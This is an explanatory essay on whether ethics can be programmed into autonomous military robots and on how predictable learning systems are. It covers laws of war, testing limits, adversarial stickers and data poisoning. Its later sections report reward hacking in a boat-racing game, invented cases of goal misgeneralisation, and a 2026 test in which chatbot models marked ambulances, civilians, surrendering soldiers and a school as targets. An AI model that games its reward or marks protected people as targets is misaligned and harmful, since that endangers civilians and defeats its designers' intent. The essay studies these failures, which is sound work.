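# Programming Ethics into Autonomous Military Robots, and the Unpredictability of Robots That Learn

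## The question, the two research projects that raised it, and the terms

Autonomous military robots are machines that carry out tasks in war without a person controlling each action. Most of those used in the 2000s scouted or cleared bombs, but a few could fire on their own. The Phalanx gun on US Navy ships, for example, uses radar to find and track incoming missiles, then shoots at them. Engineers and philosophers disagree about whether machines like this could obey the laws of war in more complicated settings. They disagree more sharply about learning robots, because the behaviour of these robots depends partly on training and not only on written instructions.

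In December 2008, Lin, Bekey and Abney of California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) finished *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a long study of the subject. They argued that people probably cannot predict with reasonable certainty what a robot will learn from experience. They worried most about robots in unstructured environments, where designers could not list or arrange the objects, people and events in advance. A city street under fire is unstructured in this sense, unlike a factory floor. They then asked how engineers could program such a robot to act ethically.

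The question had some urgency in 2008 because Congress had set targets for a third of the armed forces' deep-strike aircraft to fly without crews by 2010 and a third of their ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015. Lin and colleagues feared that these deadlines would push poorly designed machines into service. They warned about robots that learn, but on the whole they wanted military robots to succeed. They wrote that they wanted to guide research, not hinder it, and they thought that once robots could match soldiers' conduct, there would be good moral reason to let the robots do the fighting.

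### Who paid and who spoke

The US Office of Naval Research paid for the Cal Poly study through two awards. Patrick Lin, who directed the university's Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, and Keith Abney worked on the philosophy, and George Bekey worked on the engineering. Bekey had founded the robotics laboratory at the University of Southern California, according to the group's press release, *Ethics Report on Autonomous Military Robots Released* (2009). The group retained three consultants, Colin Allen, Peter Asaro and Wendell Wallach. Allen and Wallach had just published a book on teaching machines right from wrong, and much of the study's discussion of programming draws on it.

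The Navy funded the study, but it does not represent Navy policy. Lin, Bekey and Abney offered it as a preliminary investigation to inform policymakers, soldiers, scientists and the public, and they criticised the Pentagon's plan for unmanned systems, which did not contain the word "ethics". The tie to the Navy was still fairly close. Lin listed the US Naval Academy as a second affiliation in a later book chapter, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) in *Robots in War*, which repeated the study's argument about learning almost word for word.

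The Army's project began earlier, in 2006, when Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, took a proposal on robot ethics to the Army Research Office. He received $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. He planned to survey opinion in the first year, design the software in the second and build a working prototype in the third. He told the magazine that the idea had been hard to sell and that the grant was far smaller than his earlier ones from the Defense Department.

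*An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), a final report to the Army, had two objectives. The first was to gauge what soldiers, robotics researchers, policymakers and the public thought of lethal robots. The second was to embed an ethical code in a robot's controller, so that its behaviour would stay within the laws of war, the rules of engagement and the military's code of conduct. According to the cover form, the views are Arkin's and should not be read as an official Army position. Arkin could not say whether the military would ever use the software.

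Lin and colleagues thanked Arkin for discussions, described their work as a complement to his, and took their central aim from a preliminary report he wrote in 2007. Agreement between the two projects on a goal is therefore closer to one opinion than to two independent ones.

### A machine that does better than soldiers

Lin and colleagues wanted a robot that performs better than human soldiers, particularly by committing fewer war crimes and other unlawful acts, and set aside whether anyone could build a perfectly ethical one. They considered outperforming soldiers a low bar given how often soldiers break the rules. Arkin treated the same idea as a hypothesis to test. The publisher's page for his *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* quotes him as saying in a November 2008 newspaper interview that "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently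 can."

The standard changes slightly over the course of the Cal Poly study. In the opening pages the robot has to do better than soldiers, while in the conclusions it has to act at least as ethically as they do. Both versions are comparative, so showing that a robot meets either one would require rates of unlawful acts for soldiers and robots on comparable missions. Lin and colleagues cited a rough indication of the rate for soldiers, a survey by the US Army Surgeon General's Office in which about 10 percent of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating a non-combatant when it was not necessary. There was no equivalent evidence for robots, since no system in the field in 2008 had full autonomy across a wide range of situations.

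Comparing total violations could also mislead, because a robot force might commit fewer than a human one and still commit some that no soldier would. Lin and colleagues described a "first-generation problem", meaning that nobody will know exactly what kinds of error autonomous robots make until the robots have made them.

### What counts as a robot, and as autonomy

Lin and colleagues define a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts, where "thinks" means something more deliberative than a mechanical trigger. A landmine does not qualify because it is little more than a pressure switch. A remote-controlled toy car does not qualify either, because the child makes all the choices. The Predator drone qualifies because it can steer itself toward map coordinates, although a remote operator decides when to release its missiles.

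They defined autonomy in machines as the capacity to operate in the real world without any external control for extended periods, at least in some areas of operation, once someone has activated the machine. They also considered measuring autonomy by how long a machine runs before it has to check back with a human, but rejected this for ethical purposes because an armed landmine would have infinite autonomy.

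They also stipulated that calling a machine autonomous does not imply that its actions are undetermined or unpredictable. A robot can run for days with nobody at the controls and still do exactly what its program dictates in each situation. They traced the unpredictability that worried them to the size and complexity of modern software and to learning, so an autonomous machine's bad behavior is not by itself evidence about learning.

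The term "autonomous weapon" is narrower than "autonomous robot". It means a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on the subject, defines it in much the same way. Military writers often describe such weapons as "out of the loop". A weapon "in the loop" does nothing until a human completes the action, and one "on the loop" does some things by itself while a human watches and can step in. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. A soldier can usually switch a sentry gun off, but *Warfare* still counts the gun as out of the loop because it picks and engages its own targets while it is on. By this test, the Phalanx is an autonomous weapon but the Predator is not. South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun, which Samsung developed for the border with the North, can be either because it has manual and automatic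 firing modes.

### The rules a combat robot would have to follow

The laws of war, also known as international humanitarian law, are the treaties and customary rules on how force may be used in armed conflict. Lin and colleagues proposed using them, together with the rules of engagement, as a substitute for morality while engineers cannot program anything richer. These rules are attractive because states have already written them down, but they can be difficult to apply.

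Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. The casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists the lawful human targets as combatants, fighters, and civilians who are directly participating in hostilities. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law defines a military objective as an object whose nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage. If a gunman fires from a market stall, he is a lawful target, but the trader at the next stall is not, even if her broom looks like a rifle through a dusty lens. Lin and colleagues, who call the duty discrimination, named it as a key difficulty for robots.

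Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, state the customary rule that an attack is unlawful if the attacker may expect it to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A lone sniper on the roof of a full apartment block is a lawful target, but levelling the block to kill him would almost certainly break the rule. Diakonia's *The principle of proportionality*, a short legal guide, calls the rule one of the hardest in this body of law to apply, because it requires balancing two factors that have little to do with each other.

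Lin and colleagues use the same word for a different and easier requirement, that an army use no more force than its military goal needs. In their example, an army may drive the enemy off a hillside with artillery shells but not with a nuclear weapon. They could easily imagine that robots, after testing, would meet this requirement at least as well as humans. This does not justify the same optimism about the treaty rule, which requires deciding, for example, whether five civilian deaths are excessive for the sake of one destroyed radar station. That decision is harder than calculating the least force that will take a hill, because it involves more than a single goal and no common unit measures both sides.

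Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how its forces may use force in a given mission. They are often stricter than the law. A commander might forbid a patrol to fire unless someone fires on it first, although the law would let the patrol attack enemy soldiers on sight. These orders change from mission to mission, so someone would have to program them into a robot for each one. Lin and colleagues saw no special ethical problem in this as long as the orders stay within the laws of war. If an order broke those laws, a robot programmed to put the law first would not follow it, and Lin and colleagues considered this an advantage over soldiers, whom armies train to follow orders.

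### How a robot learns and how its control software fits together

A robot can learn before a mission or during it, and the difference affects how predictable the robot is. A frozen system stops learning before it is used. Engineers might train an image classifier on photographs of vehicles, fix its internal settings and install it in a drone. From then on, the same image should get the same label. In online learning, the settings keep changing in the field. A patrol vehicle might update its estimate of which ground can bear its weight after every trip, so after a month it would no longer behave exactly as it did in testing. Freezing prevents this drift but not distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions of training and testing and those the system meets in use. A classifier trained on photographs of clean tanks may fail on muddy ones even though its settings are the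 same.

Lin and colleagues expected learning algorithms to improve a robot's performance during training missions, which is compatible with turning off its learning before it goes to war. They also wrote, more loosely, that its performance should improve with practice. Their claim about unpredictability therefore has to be tested against evidence on both robots that stop learning before deployment and robots that keep learning after it.

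Lin and colleagues reported that most robots of the time had three layers of control. The bottom layer consisted of reflexes, which turned a sensor reading into a movement almost instantly. The middle layer supervised the reflexes and translated commands from the top layer. The top layer handled planning, and they placed learning there too.

Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, explained how engineers arrived at this arrangement. Earlier robots built a model of their surroundings, made a plan and then executed it, but the surroundings could change while the planner was still computing. Researchers had to chase their robots to hit the emergency stop. A rival school abandoned plans and stored as little information as possible, so that sensors drove the motors more or less directly. Those robots were quick, but if a robot's sonar briefly stopped detecting a wall, the robot had no record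 that the wall had been there. The layered design divides the software by how it uses memory. The reflexes keep almost none, the middle layer stores what has happened, and the planner makes predictions.

When a robot has to search a building, for example, the planner works out an order of rooms, which may take a while. The middle layer breaks the plan into simple behaviours, such as passing through a doorway or following a wall, and switches to another when one fails. The reflexes keep the robot from scraping the wall. Gat thought it impossible for these low-level routines never to fail on real robots, so he asked that they detect their failures and let the layers above recover. Arkin's ethical software extends a design of this general type, with a component that can block a lethal action the rest of the system has proposed.

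### Three claims to keep apart

People arguing about combat robots tend not to separate three claims: that learning makes the robots unpredictable, that engineers can program ethical constraints into them, and that their lack of emotion and real moral choice is an obstacle to ethical conduct. Each could be true or false regardless of the others. Even if nobody could predict the route a learning robot will take through a town, a separate program could still stop it from ever firing at a hospital. A robot that only follows its program could also obey every rule of war without making any moral choice.

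Both projects contain mixed views of emotion. Lin and colleagues counted a robot's freedom from fear, stress and vengeance among its chief advantages, yet they wrote that roboticists were far from reproducing the emotional and cognitive skills a full moral agent would need. Arkin wanted robots that might act more humanely than people do under great stress, and he gave his prototype simulated guilt.

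The evidence on unpredictability comes from conceptual arguments, experiments on learning systems, accidents, combat use and official reviews. Software prototypes and later tests provide evidence on whether ethical constraints can be programmed. Surveys, psychology and moral philosophy address emotion and choice.

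## The argument that a learning robot cannot be predicted

Lin and colleagues began by rejecting as outdated the belief that a robot will do only what its programmers have told it to do. The belief was reasonable when one person could write and understand a whole program. By 2008, teams were writing programs with millions of lines of code, and no member knew the whole program. Parts of such a program may interact in untested ways, so no individual can be certain what a given command will do. Lin and colleagues added that sheer complexity may produce emergent behaviours, meaning ones that nobody programmed.

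This part of the argument applies to any large program, whether or not it learns. One example Lin and colleagues gave was the blackout of summer 2003, when a single fallen tree set off a chain of computer-initiated power cuts across the eastern United States and Canada. The cuts spread too fast for people to stop, and tens of millions of customers lost power. Lin and colleagues did not blame learning for the blackout, but they worried that armed machines acting at similar speeds could start a chain of events that nobody could halt.

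War is too varied for designers to list every event that a robot will meet in combat and write a response to each one, so the robot has to learn the proper responses. Lin and colleagues doubted that anyone could predict what it would learn, because designers who could do so would program the robot directly.

An unstructured environment makes the robot harder to predict at each of these steps. In a factory, the same part arrives at the same place every few seconds, so a modest number of tests will cover most of what the software has to handle. On a city street, the software has to handle far more combinations of inputs, and more of its parts may interact in untested ways. Designers also have more events to program for, so they leave more to learning, and they have less control over the experience from which the robot learns.

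### What the need for learning implies

The last step of the argument is weaker than it looks, because engineers often use learning even when they know exactly what result they want. For example, the designers of a machine that reads handwritten postcodes know that it should read a seven as a seven, but they cannot write down what a seven looks like as dots of ink. They can still predict that the machine, after enough training, will read most clear sevens correctly, though not which smudged seven it will take for a one. Their inability to write the rule by hand therefore shows that they cannot foresee every case, which is a smaller problem than being unable to predict the machine's behaviour at all.

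The timing of the prediction also matters. Lin and colleagues asked what a robot will learn, which is a question about future training. Once engineers have frozen the system, they can test what it does without having foreseen how the training would go.

The argument is more convincing about new situations. Learning appealed to Lin and colleagues partly because it might let a robot respond to events its designers had not anticipated. The designers have not written or tested a response to those events, and they may never have considered what the right response would be. They therefore know least about how the robot will act in the cases for which they wanted it to learn. This applies equally to a frozen system and one that keeps learning.

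### Foreseeing a move and limiting it

An engineer can sometimes limit what a machine does without being able to predict each action. For example, nobody can say what move a strong chess program will make in a complicated position without running the program or one like it, but an engineer can prove that the move will be legal. A typical program first lists every legal move in the current position. A second part of the program, which may have learned from millions of games, ranks those moves, and the program plays the highest-ranked one. If the code that makes the list is correct, every move the program plays is legal, however strange the ranking. The proof does not depend on the learned part, so it would still hold if the program kept learning during the game.

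CNA (2017), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, called AI "fundamentally unpredictable" and cited a common kind of evidence, a match of the board game Go in which a program beat the champion Lee Sedol. In the second game, the program made a move that astonished the experts. The move was still legal, and nobody watching had reason to expect otherwise. The episode is good evidence that people cannot foresee such a program's choices, but not that they cannot limit them.

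*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do, whether the outcome is correct or incorrect. By that definition, a brilliant Go move that nobody expected is a failure of prediction. This might matter to a commander, since a robot that takes a clever but unexpected route could disrupt the plans of the troops around it. Under the laws of war, the most important question is whether engineers can rule out unlawful actions.

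### Why "do not shoot a civilian" is harder to check

The chess proof works because the program has the exact position, the rules define a legal move in terms of that position, and moving a piece has no side effects. A robot on a street has to infer who is a civilian from camera images, sounds and heat readings. Lin and colleagues described a robot outside a safe house that would combine acoustic, visual, ground-movement and temperature data with reports from aircraft to estimate how many combatants were inside. They accepted that any decision to use lethal force would rest on probabilities and that certainty would not be possible.

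So the rule that engineers can write is something like "do not fire if the estimated probability that this person is a civilian is above 1 percent". They may be able to prove that the robot obeys this rule, much as they can for chess. But the robot could obey it and still fire on a child whom the software has wrongly scored as almost certainly a combatant. Even if the software mislabels only one civilian in 1,000, a robot that observes 5,000 civilians in a week will mislabel about five of them on average, while obeying its rule every time.

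Better cameras would help only up to a point, because a person's legal status depends partly on what the person is doing and why. A man digging beside a road may be burying a bomb or mending a drain. A civilian may be a lawful target while he is burying a bomb, and a soldier is no longer a lawful target once he has surrendered. The effects of a shot are also uncertain, because a bystander can step into the line of fire after the robot has decided to shoot.

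Other limits are closer to the rules of chess, because a robot can follow them without judging anyone's status. Engineers can program a robot not to fire outside a given area, after a given hour or more than a given number of times. These rules depend only on a position receiver, a clock and a counter, although these devices can fail or be attacked. According to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, predictability depends on the technical design, the environment and the complexity of the task, and limiting the task, area and time of operation makes outcomes more predictable.

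South Korea's sentry gun in the Demilitarized Zone relies heavily on this approach. Lin and colleagues noted that the gun does not need to separate friend from foe, because the army presumes that anyone who enters the zone is an enemy. The gun only has to establish where a person is, which is easier than establishing who the person is. But the presumption can be false, and the gun can follow its rule perfectly and still kill a civilian, such as a defector or a lost farmer who walks into the zone.

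### Technical and operational predictability

The chess program is predictable in one sense and unpredictable in another. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), makes a similar distinction between technical and operational predictability. Technical predictability is the degree to which a system performs a task as consistently as it did in testing, in earlier use or on its training data. Operational predictability is the degree to which people can anticipate the system's individual actions once they have deployed it.

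A drone that maps tunnels could score high on the first and low on the second. If it has mapped a hundred tunnels without a crash, its operators may have good reason to expect that it will map the next one. But they do not know what is in that tunnel, so they cannot say where the drone will turn or how long it will stay, even if they know its software thoroughly. The ICRC makes a related distinction between predictability in a narrow sense, knowing the process by which a system carries out its task, and in a broad sense, knowing the outcome.

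Lin and colleagues did not separate technical predictability from operational predictability. Learning from data mainly threatens technical predictability, because performance on the training data may not carry over to the field. Autonomy itself lowers operational predictability, even when people have written every line of the program. Armies already accept a good deal of operational unpredictability from soldiers, since an officer who sends out a patrol does not know each step it will take.

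Unpredictability still makes the rule of proportionality harder to apply. A commander who sends an armed robot to search a district for ten hours does not know which attacks it will make, and so has to judge the expected harm across everything it might do. A good test record helps, but a smaller district and a shorter search may help more.

Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They reported that systems which carry out every step of a mission autonomously are probably neither technically feasible nor legally permissible, but that autonomy limited to specific tasks and conditions could be both. They also called autonomous weapons "inherently unpredictable". This is fair for operational predictability but too sweeping for technical predictability, which varies with the system and the task.

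### Five sources of unpredictability, and what freezing removes

A robot may surprise people because its software is complex, it meets conditions that differ from its training, it is still learning, it interacts with other machines, or an enemy is looking for its weaknesses. Preventing the robot from learning in the field removes only one of these causes.

A frozen program may be as large and complex as any other, but its failures are easier to investigate. If engineers have recorded the inputs and the software contains no randomness, they can rerun the case and reproduce the error. For a robot that has kept learning, they would also need a record of its settings at the moment of the failure.

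Distribution shift also remains, and freezing can make it worse. A frozen vehicle trained on dry roads will treat the first snowfall like any other input, and will do the same the next day. A vehicle that learns online might adapt, but it might adapt badly, and nobody would have tested the software it was then running. Wendell Wallach, a consultant to the Cal Poly study, opposed fielding weapons that change their own programming. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he pointed out that each newly learned task can alter a system's behaviour. Retraining a frozen system can alter its behaviour too, so a freeze lasts only until the manufacturer sends out the next update.

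Robots can interact in surprising ways even when each one is simple and its program is fixed. Suppose two opposing sentry robots each aim at any machine that aims at them, and fire after a warning period. One false detection could then start an exchange of fire that neither side's engineers would have seen by testing their own robot alone. Testing robots together is difficult because the combinations multiply. If one robot can be in ten relevant situations, five robots can be in 100,000 combinations. In 2008 Lin and colleagues reported that nobody yet knew how to organise the control of robot groups properly. Spazian and colleagues warned of hidden interactions, among the parts of one system and between systems in a swarm, that create feedback loops. They thought these interactions more likely in systems that rely on machine learning.

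Unlike the other sources, an enemy searches for failures. In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, listed several attacks on neural networks, a type of learned software. They included adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, so that the network mislabels them, and data poisoning, which corrupts the data the network learns from. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, examined the same threat for the Air Force and expected the most likely risks to come through cyber access to the training or operational data, the model, the software around it or its output.

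Freezing a robot's learning stops an enemy from teaching it bad habits in the field, but not from poisoning the training data. It also leaves any weakness in place, so an enemy who captures one robot can study it and use any attack that works on it against every robot with the same settings.

### How much testing can show

Prediction can be a matter of degree. Wallach wrote that nothing short of a law of physics is absolutely predictable, and that one can in theory express the predictability of everything else as a probability. Testers can estimate that probability for a robot whose learning has been frozen by running it many times and counting the failures, but the number of runs needed makes this difficult.

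Suppose a robot has a fixed probability p of failing in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability that it gets through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually want to rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation of the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate the rule of three.

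To show that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 trials, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. For one in 10,000, they need about 30,000. If one failure occurs during testing, they need about 4,700 trials to support the claim of one in 1,000. Even that rate may be too high for a weapon. At one failure in 1,000, a force whose robots make 10,000 decisions about whether to fire would expect about ten failures.

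The calculation is also valid only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Running a frozen classifier 3,000 times on the same photograph amounts to one trial, because the answer will be the same each time. Three thousand photographs from one sunny afternoon are better, but testers can learn little from them about how the classifier performs in fog. Suppose a tenth of a robot's real missions take place in conditions the testers never included. Completing 3,000 trials without a failure limits the failure rate in the other nine tenths to about one in 1,000. In the untested tenth the robot might fail every time, so the overall failure rate could be as high as about one in ten.

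Distribution shift therefore makes the statistics unreliable as well as the robot. Online learning also undermines them, because the testers estimated p for the version they examined, and the version in the field may have a different p. An enemy undermines them more thoroughly. A failure that occurs once in a million random trials is harmless for most purposes, but an enemy who learns what causes it can make it happen every day.

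Spazian and colleagues concluded that testing cannot necessarily validate a complex system against every problem it might meet in a complex environment. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists undetected failures in real-world use among the dangers of AI-powered weapons, and attributes them to gaps in validation and to people's excessive trust in the software's output.

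### The argument from computability

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) argued that there are mathematical limits to proving in advance that a robot will behave well, as engineers might hope to do if tests cannot cover every case. They were responding to the suggestion that engineers could make robots morally superior to soldiers by programming rules such as the Geneva Conventions into them.

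The argument rests on the halting problem, which Alan Turing studied in the 1930s. The problem is to write a checker that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run forever. No such checker can exist. If one did, a programmer could use it to build a second program that takes any program as input and uses the checker to determine whether that program would finish when given its own code. The second program then runs forever if the answer is yes and finishes if the answer is no. Given its own code, it would do the opposite of what the checker predicted, so the checker would be wrong.

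Englert and colleagues turned this into a moral choice. An engineer with a criminal past, who claims to have reformed, delivers the software for a railway switch, along with its full source code. A robot has to decide whether to release her. She should go free if the software can never send a trolley onto a track where people are working, and stay in custody if some input would make it do so. The robot has all the code, and the code determines the right answer, but they proved that no algorithm can find that answer in every such case.

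The proof holds even if switch software, unlike programs in general, always responds quickly and never runs forever. For any program B and input y, one can write switch software that, when it receives a signal n digits long, runs B on y for at most n steps. If B finishes within those steps, the software executes a harmful instruction, and otherwise it does nothing. This software always responds quickly, yet some signal will trigger the harmful instruction if and only if B eventually finishes on y. A robot that could always determine whether any signal would trigger the instruction could therefore solve the halting problem.

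In the military version, drones land on suspicious vehicles, inspect the autopilot's program, and must use deadly force if and only if the program is malicious. The same proof shows that no drone can always make this decision correctly.

The theorem is sound, but it establishes much less about real weapons than the example suggests. It concerns the worst case, and Englert and colleagues acknowledged that such cases might be rare and artificial. It is also about judging arbitrary computer programs, whereas a robot deciding whether a man with a rifle is a combatant will usually go wrong because it lacks information about him, and people go wrong for the same reason. Englert and colleagues did not claim that a human guard would do better with the engineer's code.

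Even in their own example, a drone could avoid shooting at vehicles with sound software. It could run the autopilot's program on one possible input after another and fire only if it found an input that triggered the harmful instruction. It would never mistake a sound program for a malicious one, but it could never confirm that a program was sound, because there would always be another input to try, and any time limit would let some malicious programs through. The theorem therefore rules out a drone that always judges correctly, but not one whose only mistake is to hold fire on some vehicles with malicious software.

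Englert and colleagues also applied the result to the robot's own software, to support the suspicion that the moral behaviour of AI will be hard to predict or verify. The result implies that no general tool can check every possible robot program, but engineers can still check a particular program if they write it in a form that they know how to verify, as they do with the list of legal moves in chess. Englert and colleagues favoured banning autonomous weapons, and they feared that a government might misuse their theorem to excuse a robot's war crime as provably unavoidable. But they also recommended that regulators require manufacturers of intelligent machines to supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. For a weapon, such a proof could cover what the software does with a person it has labelled a civilian, but not whether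 the label is correct, because that depends on the person and the sensors, which are outside the program.

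## What experiments on learning systems show

Engineers cannot prove that a robot labels people correctly, so they have to test it. Researchers also run experiments on other concerns about learning robots, such as whether a trained system pursues the goal its designers intended and whether it still works in places they never mapped.

### Recognising targets in images

A direct way to measure distribution shift is to train a program on pictures from one period and test it on pictures from another. Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues did this with satellite photographs in 2021, as part of a set of tests called WILDS. Their program sorted each picture into one of 62 categories of building or land use, including hospitals and military facilities. They trained it on images taken before 2013, and it correctly classified about 60 percent of other images from those years. On images from 2016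 onward, it was right 53 percent of the time overall but only about 32 percent of the time in Africa, its worst region, so the overall figure would have been a poor guide for an army using the program there.

War changes the surroundings faster than a few years of peacetime construction do. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) points out that a system trained at the start of a conflict may become less accurate as the conflict goes on, for example because one side changes its uniforms.

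An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The program they were attacking classified it as a speed limit sign in every photograph from their controlled tests and in about 85 percent of the video frames they shot from a moving car. They designed the stickers with full knowledge of the program, which an enemy would have to steal or approximate. In CSIS's 2024 interview *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, Matt Turek of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said a purpose-made sticker might stop a program from detecting a tank or make it classify the tank as a school bus. DARPA had paid for defences against such attacks and passed some to other parts of the Pentagon, but Turek gave no figures for how often they work.

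A test from November 2026 comes closer to the legal duty of distinction. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) tested general-purpose AI models, the kind that run chatbots, on drone and satellite images. According to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* (2026), the drone images were computer-generated battlefield scenes, and the researchers asked the models to draw boxes around military targets. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71 percent of its responses to a plain request. In some scenes it drew boxes around ambulances and medical staff, and in one it marked 14 civilians. Models from several companies marked surrendering soldiers.

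AI models were asked to identify military targets in satellite photographs of Minab, in southern Iran, where a school stands beside a military compound. US missiles reportedly hit the school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, most of them schoolchildren. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69 percent of its responses, twice the rate of any other company's model. OpenAI's three models never marked it. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable" and said it was building more safeguards.

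The 71 percent figure measures willingness to mark targets, and a model that refused every request would make no mistakes about schools. The 69 percent figure measures a mistake about one site, so it is not a general error rate. Anthropic did not build these models to aim weapons, and its rules forbid that use.

Changes between versions matter more for predictability. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6 percent of its satellite responses, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92 percent. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44 percent to 13 percent. If an army had tested one version and then installed the next, its test results would have been out of date.

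### Rewards that miss the intent

A robot that sees everything correctly can still misbehave if its designers rewarded the wrong thing. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward, which is its only description of what its designers want. A training algorithm then adjusts the program's settings so that it more often chooses actions that lead to a high total reward.

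In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a well-known failure of this kind in a program learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players understand that they should finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game, however, gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that a program that scored well would also race well.

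The program found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared a short time after a boat hit them. It learned to drive in a circle there, timing each lap so that it arrived as the targets came back. It crashed into other boats, caught fire repeatedly and went the wrong way along the track, but its average score was about 20 percent higher than human players' average.

Suppose a normal race earns F points, while one lap of the lagoon earns c points and takes t seconds. In a game that lasts T seconds, circling earns about cT/t points, so it beats racing whenever cT/t is greater than F. If a race is worth 1,000 points and a ten-second lap is worth 60, circling wins in any game longer than about 167 seconds. Circling is then the correct solution to the problem the designers set, and a better learning algorithm would only find it sooner.

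This case supports Lin and colleagues' doubt that anyone can foresee what a machine will learn. But the researchers discovered the problem by watching the boat, before anyone relied on it. A weapon's designers could also watch it in training, although they would need to recognise misconduct. A slight tendency to classify people of uncertain status as combatants is harder to spot than a burning boat going backwards.

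Colijn and Podar imagine a military equivalent, in which designers reward a system for reducing the sound of gunfire and it starts attacking building sites and fireworks. Designers could choose a less crude measure, but they need some measure. They cannot reward a robot for sparing civilians unless the training algorithm has data on who the civilians were. Designers have this information in a simulator because they put the civilians there, but on a real street they would have to use an estimate, and the robot would learn to satisfy that estimate.

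Colijn and Podar distinguish this problem from goal misgeneralisation, in which a system performs well in training but has learned a different goal from the intended one. The two goals lead to the same behaviour until conditions change. In their invented example, a drone meant to track enemy movements starts following aid convoys. This would be harder to catch than the boat's behaviour, because the drone would have a perfect training record if the training area contained no convoys.

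### Learned controllers in real vehicles

Learning did much better in experiments on vehicles. In the early 2000s DARPA tested off-road robots that relied on pre-scripted behaviours. The robots got trapped in natural dead ends, and people had to rescue them repeatedly except on open ground or dirt roads. A second DARPA programme, Learning Applied to Ground Vehicles, ran from 2004 to 2008 and gave eight research teams identical robots, each about the size of a shopping cart. The teams sent their software to government testers, who ran it on courses the teams had never seen and compared it with a standard program on the same robot. By the end, average speeds had roughly tripled, and the robots could usefully assess ground up to 100 metres away.

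That was a well-controlled experiment in an unstructured environment, and it ended the same year Lin and colleagues finished their study. The robots weighed about 100 kilograms and could travel at up to about three miles an hour, so their mistakes were unlikely to do much harm. They also judged the ground mostly from colour and texture and did not have to recognise objects.

DARPA's more recent off-road programme, RACER, used full-sized vehicles. According to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026), the programme's software drives without GPS or a prepared map. In October 2025 an Army unit used a heavy RACER vehicle to clear a lane through a minefield with a rocket-projected explosive line. The next month a cavalry regiment used lighter ones as scouts for the opposing side in a live exercise in California. DARPA reported that the software could adapt to new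 terrain in about a day, while earlier systems had needed weeks of retraining.

Defence Blog reports what the vehicles did and one sergeant's approval, but not how often they failed, how often a person had to take over, or what would have stopped a vehicle that went wrong. The demonstrations show that learned controllers can do this work, but not how reliably. Fast adaptation also makes testing harder, because if the software changes in a day, testers have only a day to find out what else has changed with it.

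DARPA first tested air combat programs in simulated dogfights, where in 2020 a program made by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The program had perfect information about the other aircraft's position, and it favoured head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. A pilot who saw only the score would not have known that it flew this way.

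DARPA and the Air Force then put learned controllers into the X-62A, a modified F-16. In April 2024 DARPA announced that the aircraft had made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, ending in dogfights against a crewed F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off, and the testers tried defensive manoeuvres before offensive ones. DARPA said that the pilots never had to use the switch during the dogfights, but it did not disclose who won.

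These trials count against the broad claim that learning makes machines unpredictable in every important respect. If it did, it would have been reckless for a pilot to sit in that cockpit. The learned controllers coped with unmapped terrain and an opponent who was free to manoeuvre, the kind of conditions in which Lin and colleagues expected trouble. However, people were ready to take over, and the testers had cleared almost everyone else from the ranges.

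Turek suggested that flying came first because physics limits what an aircraft can do, and a child is unlikely to run out in front of it. He thought that self-driving cars faced more surprises that designers cannot anticipate.

Choosing whom to attack differs from both tasks, partly because the feedback is less reliable. When a vehicle drives into a bush, its sensors register within a second whether the bush was soft, and its software can learn from the result. A robot that shoots a man may never receive any signal about whether he was a combatant. If nobody investigates, or if investigators count every dead man as an enemy, the robot's record will look good however many mistakes it makes. A shot also can't be undone, whereas a vehicle can stop and reverse when its reading of the ground is uncertain.

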